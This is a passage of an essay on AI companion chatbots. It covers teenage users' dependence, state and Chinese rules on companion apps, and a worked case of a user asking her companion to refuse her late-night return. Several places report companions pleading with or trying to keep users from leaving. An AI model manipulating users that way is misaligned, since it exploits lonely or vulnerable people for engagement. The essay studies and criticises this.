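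Namvarpour and colleagues found similar distress among teenagers. One was upset when several favorite characters vanished, even though they thought their dependence had been unhealthy. Another couldn't sleep for worry that an update might remove a character by morning. In November 2025 Character.AI began restricting open-ended chats for everyone under 18, which distressed many teenagers who had relied on its characters.

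In 17 of the posts, teenagers said they had stopped using Character.AI because its filters made the conversations dull or frustrating. But the filters did nothing about the loneliness that had led some of them to the app, and others went looking for a replacement. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control how they leave, with natural stopping points and a way to save a conversation. A company that has to remove a companion could at least give people notice and a chance to say goodbye.

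### The law on companion chatbots

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots, mainly by requiring reminders and emergency plans. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a human.

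California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. An earlier version would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

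A reminder after three hours will miss most sessions if nearly all of them last less than an hour, as in the MIT survey. Leah, who talks for 40 minutes, would never see it. The reminder also doesn't stop a companion from pleading with users when they try to leave.

Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required emotional companionship services to provide an easy way out and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave. They would also have barred companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. A rule about exits is easier to enforce than one about dependence, because an inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot 200 times and count the replies that try to keep the user from leaving, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

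Other legislatures are still deciding what to do. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) from JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission on technology, considers emotional and relational harms and discusses two chatbot bills from the state's last session.

### "Don't let me come back tonight"

At 11 p.m. Leah tells her AI companion, "Don't let me come back tonight." At midnight she opens the app again and writes that she can't sleep and wants to talk.

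Her earlier request is a stronger reason to refuse than the January exclusion was in the gambling case. She made it to the companion itself, she had exactly this situation in mind, and it expires in the morning. If the companion wrongly holds her to it, she loses one conversation.

At 11 p.m., the companion can make it easier for the user to stop at midnight by asking when the restriction should end and confirming that it will still respond in an emergency. Then it should say a short goodnight, without asking a question or hinting at what they might discuss tomorrow.

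When Leah returns, the companion should reply just as briefly: "You asked not to chat again tonight. Are you safe, or has something happened?" It has to ask because she presumably didn't mean to rule out help in an emergency.

| Leah's answer | What the companion should do |
|---|---|
| She is fine and just wants to talk | End the conversation until morning |
| Her father has gone into hospital | Help with that, and encourage her to call someone close to her |
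| She is thinking of hurting herself | Drop the restriction, give her a crisis line and help her reach a person |
| She says the request was silly and she has changed her mind | Keep to it tonight, and offer to change the arrangement tomorrow |

Leah's earlier request, like the gambler's, would be useless if she could cancel it instantly, and it lasts only one night. That is the reply to a defender of compliance, who will object to the last row because her latest request is clear.

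A harm reductionist might prefer to let Leah chat for ten minutes. If she is lonely and has nobody to call, a brief chat could be better for her than lying awake until three. This is reasonable if she chooses it in advance. If she hasn't, the plan depends on the companion being able to end the chat after ten minutes, and she may have asked for help because it can't easily do that.

The companion also has to refuse without getting into a long conversation. An assistant that declines to name a casino can still spend an hour talking to a gambler about their craving. But if Leah's companion spent an hour discussing her wish to use it less, it would defeat her purpose, because she would be using it for that hour.

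The refusal also shouldn't come from the character Leah is attached to. The woman whose AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments kept trying to win him back, and Leah might do the same if her character refused her. A plain message from the app, worded the same way every time, wouldn't create a rift with the character for her to repair.

Words alone may not be enough, so the company could let Leah lock the app until morning, similar to the daily limits in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. The locked app should still show emergency numbers and a way to get urgent help. The lock wouldn't stop Leah from opening a different chatbot, because companion apps have no equivalent of GAMSTOP. The company would also have to accept fewer visits.

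If Leah instead says, "Don't ever let me come back," the companion shouldn't immediately delete itself and their history. She may want to leave for good but still be distressed if it vanishes that night. It could offer to lock the app at once while keeping her data for a few weeks, or help her set shorter sessions and a final date. It should let her choose, and on the last day it shouldn't ask her to stay.
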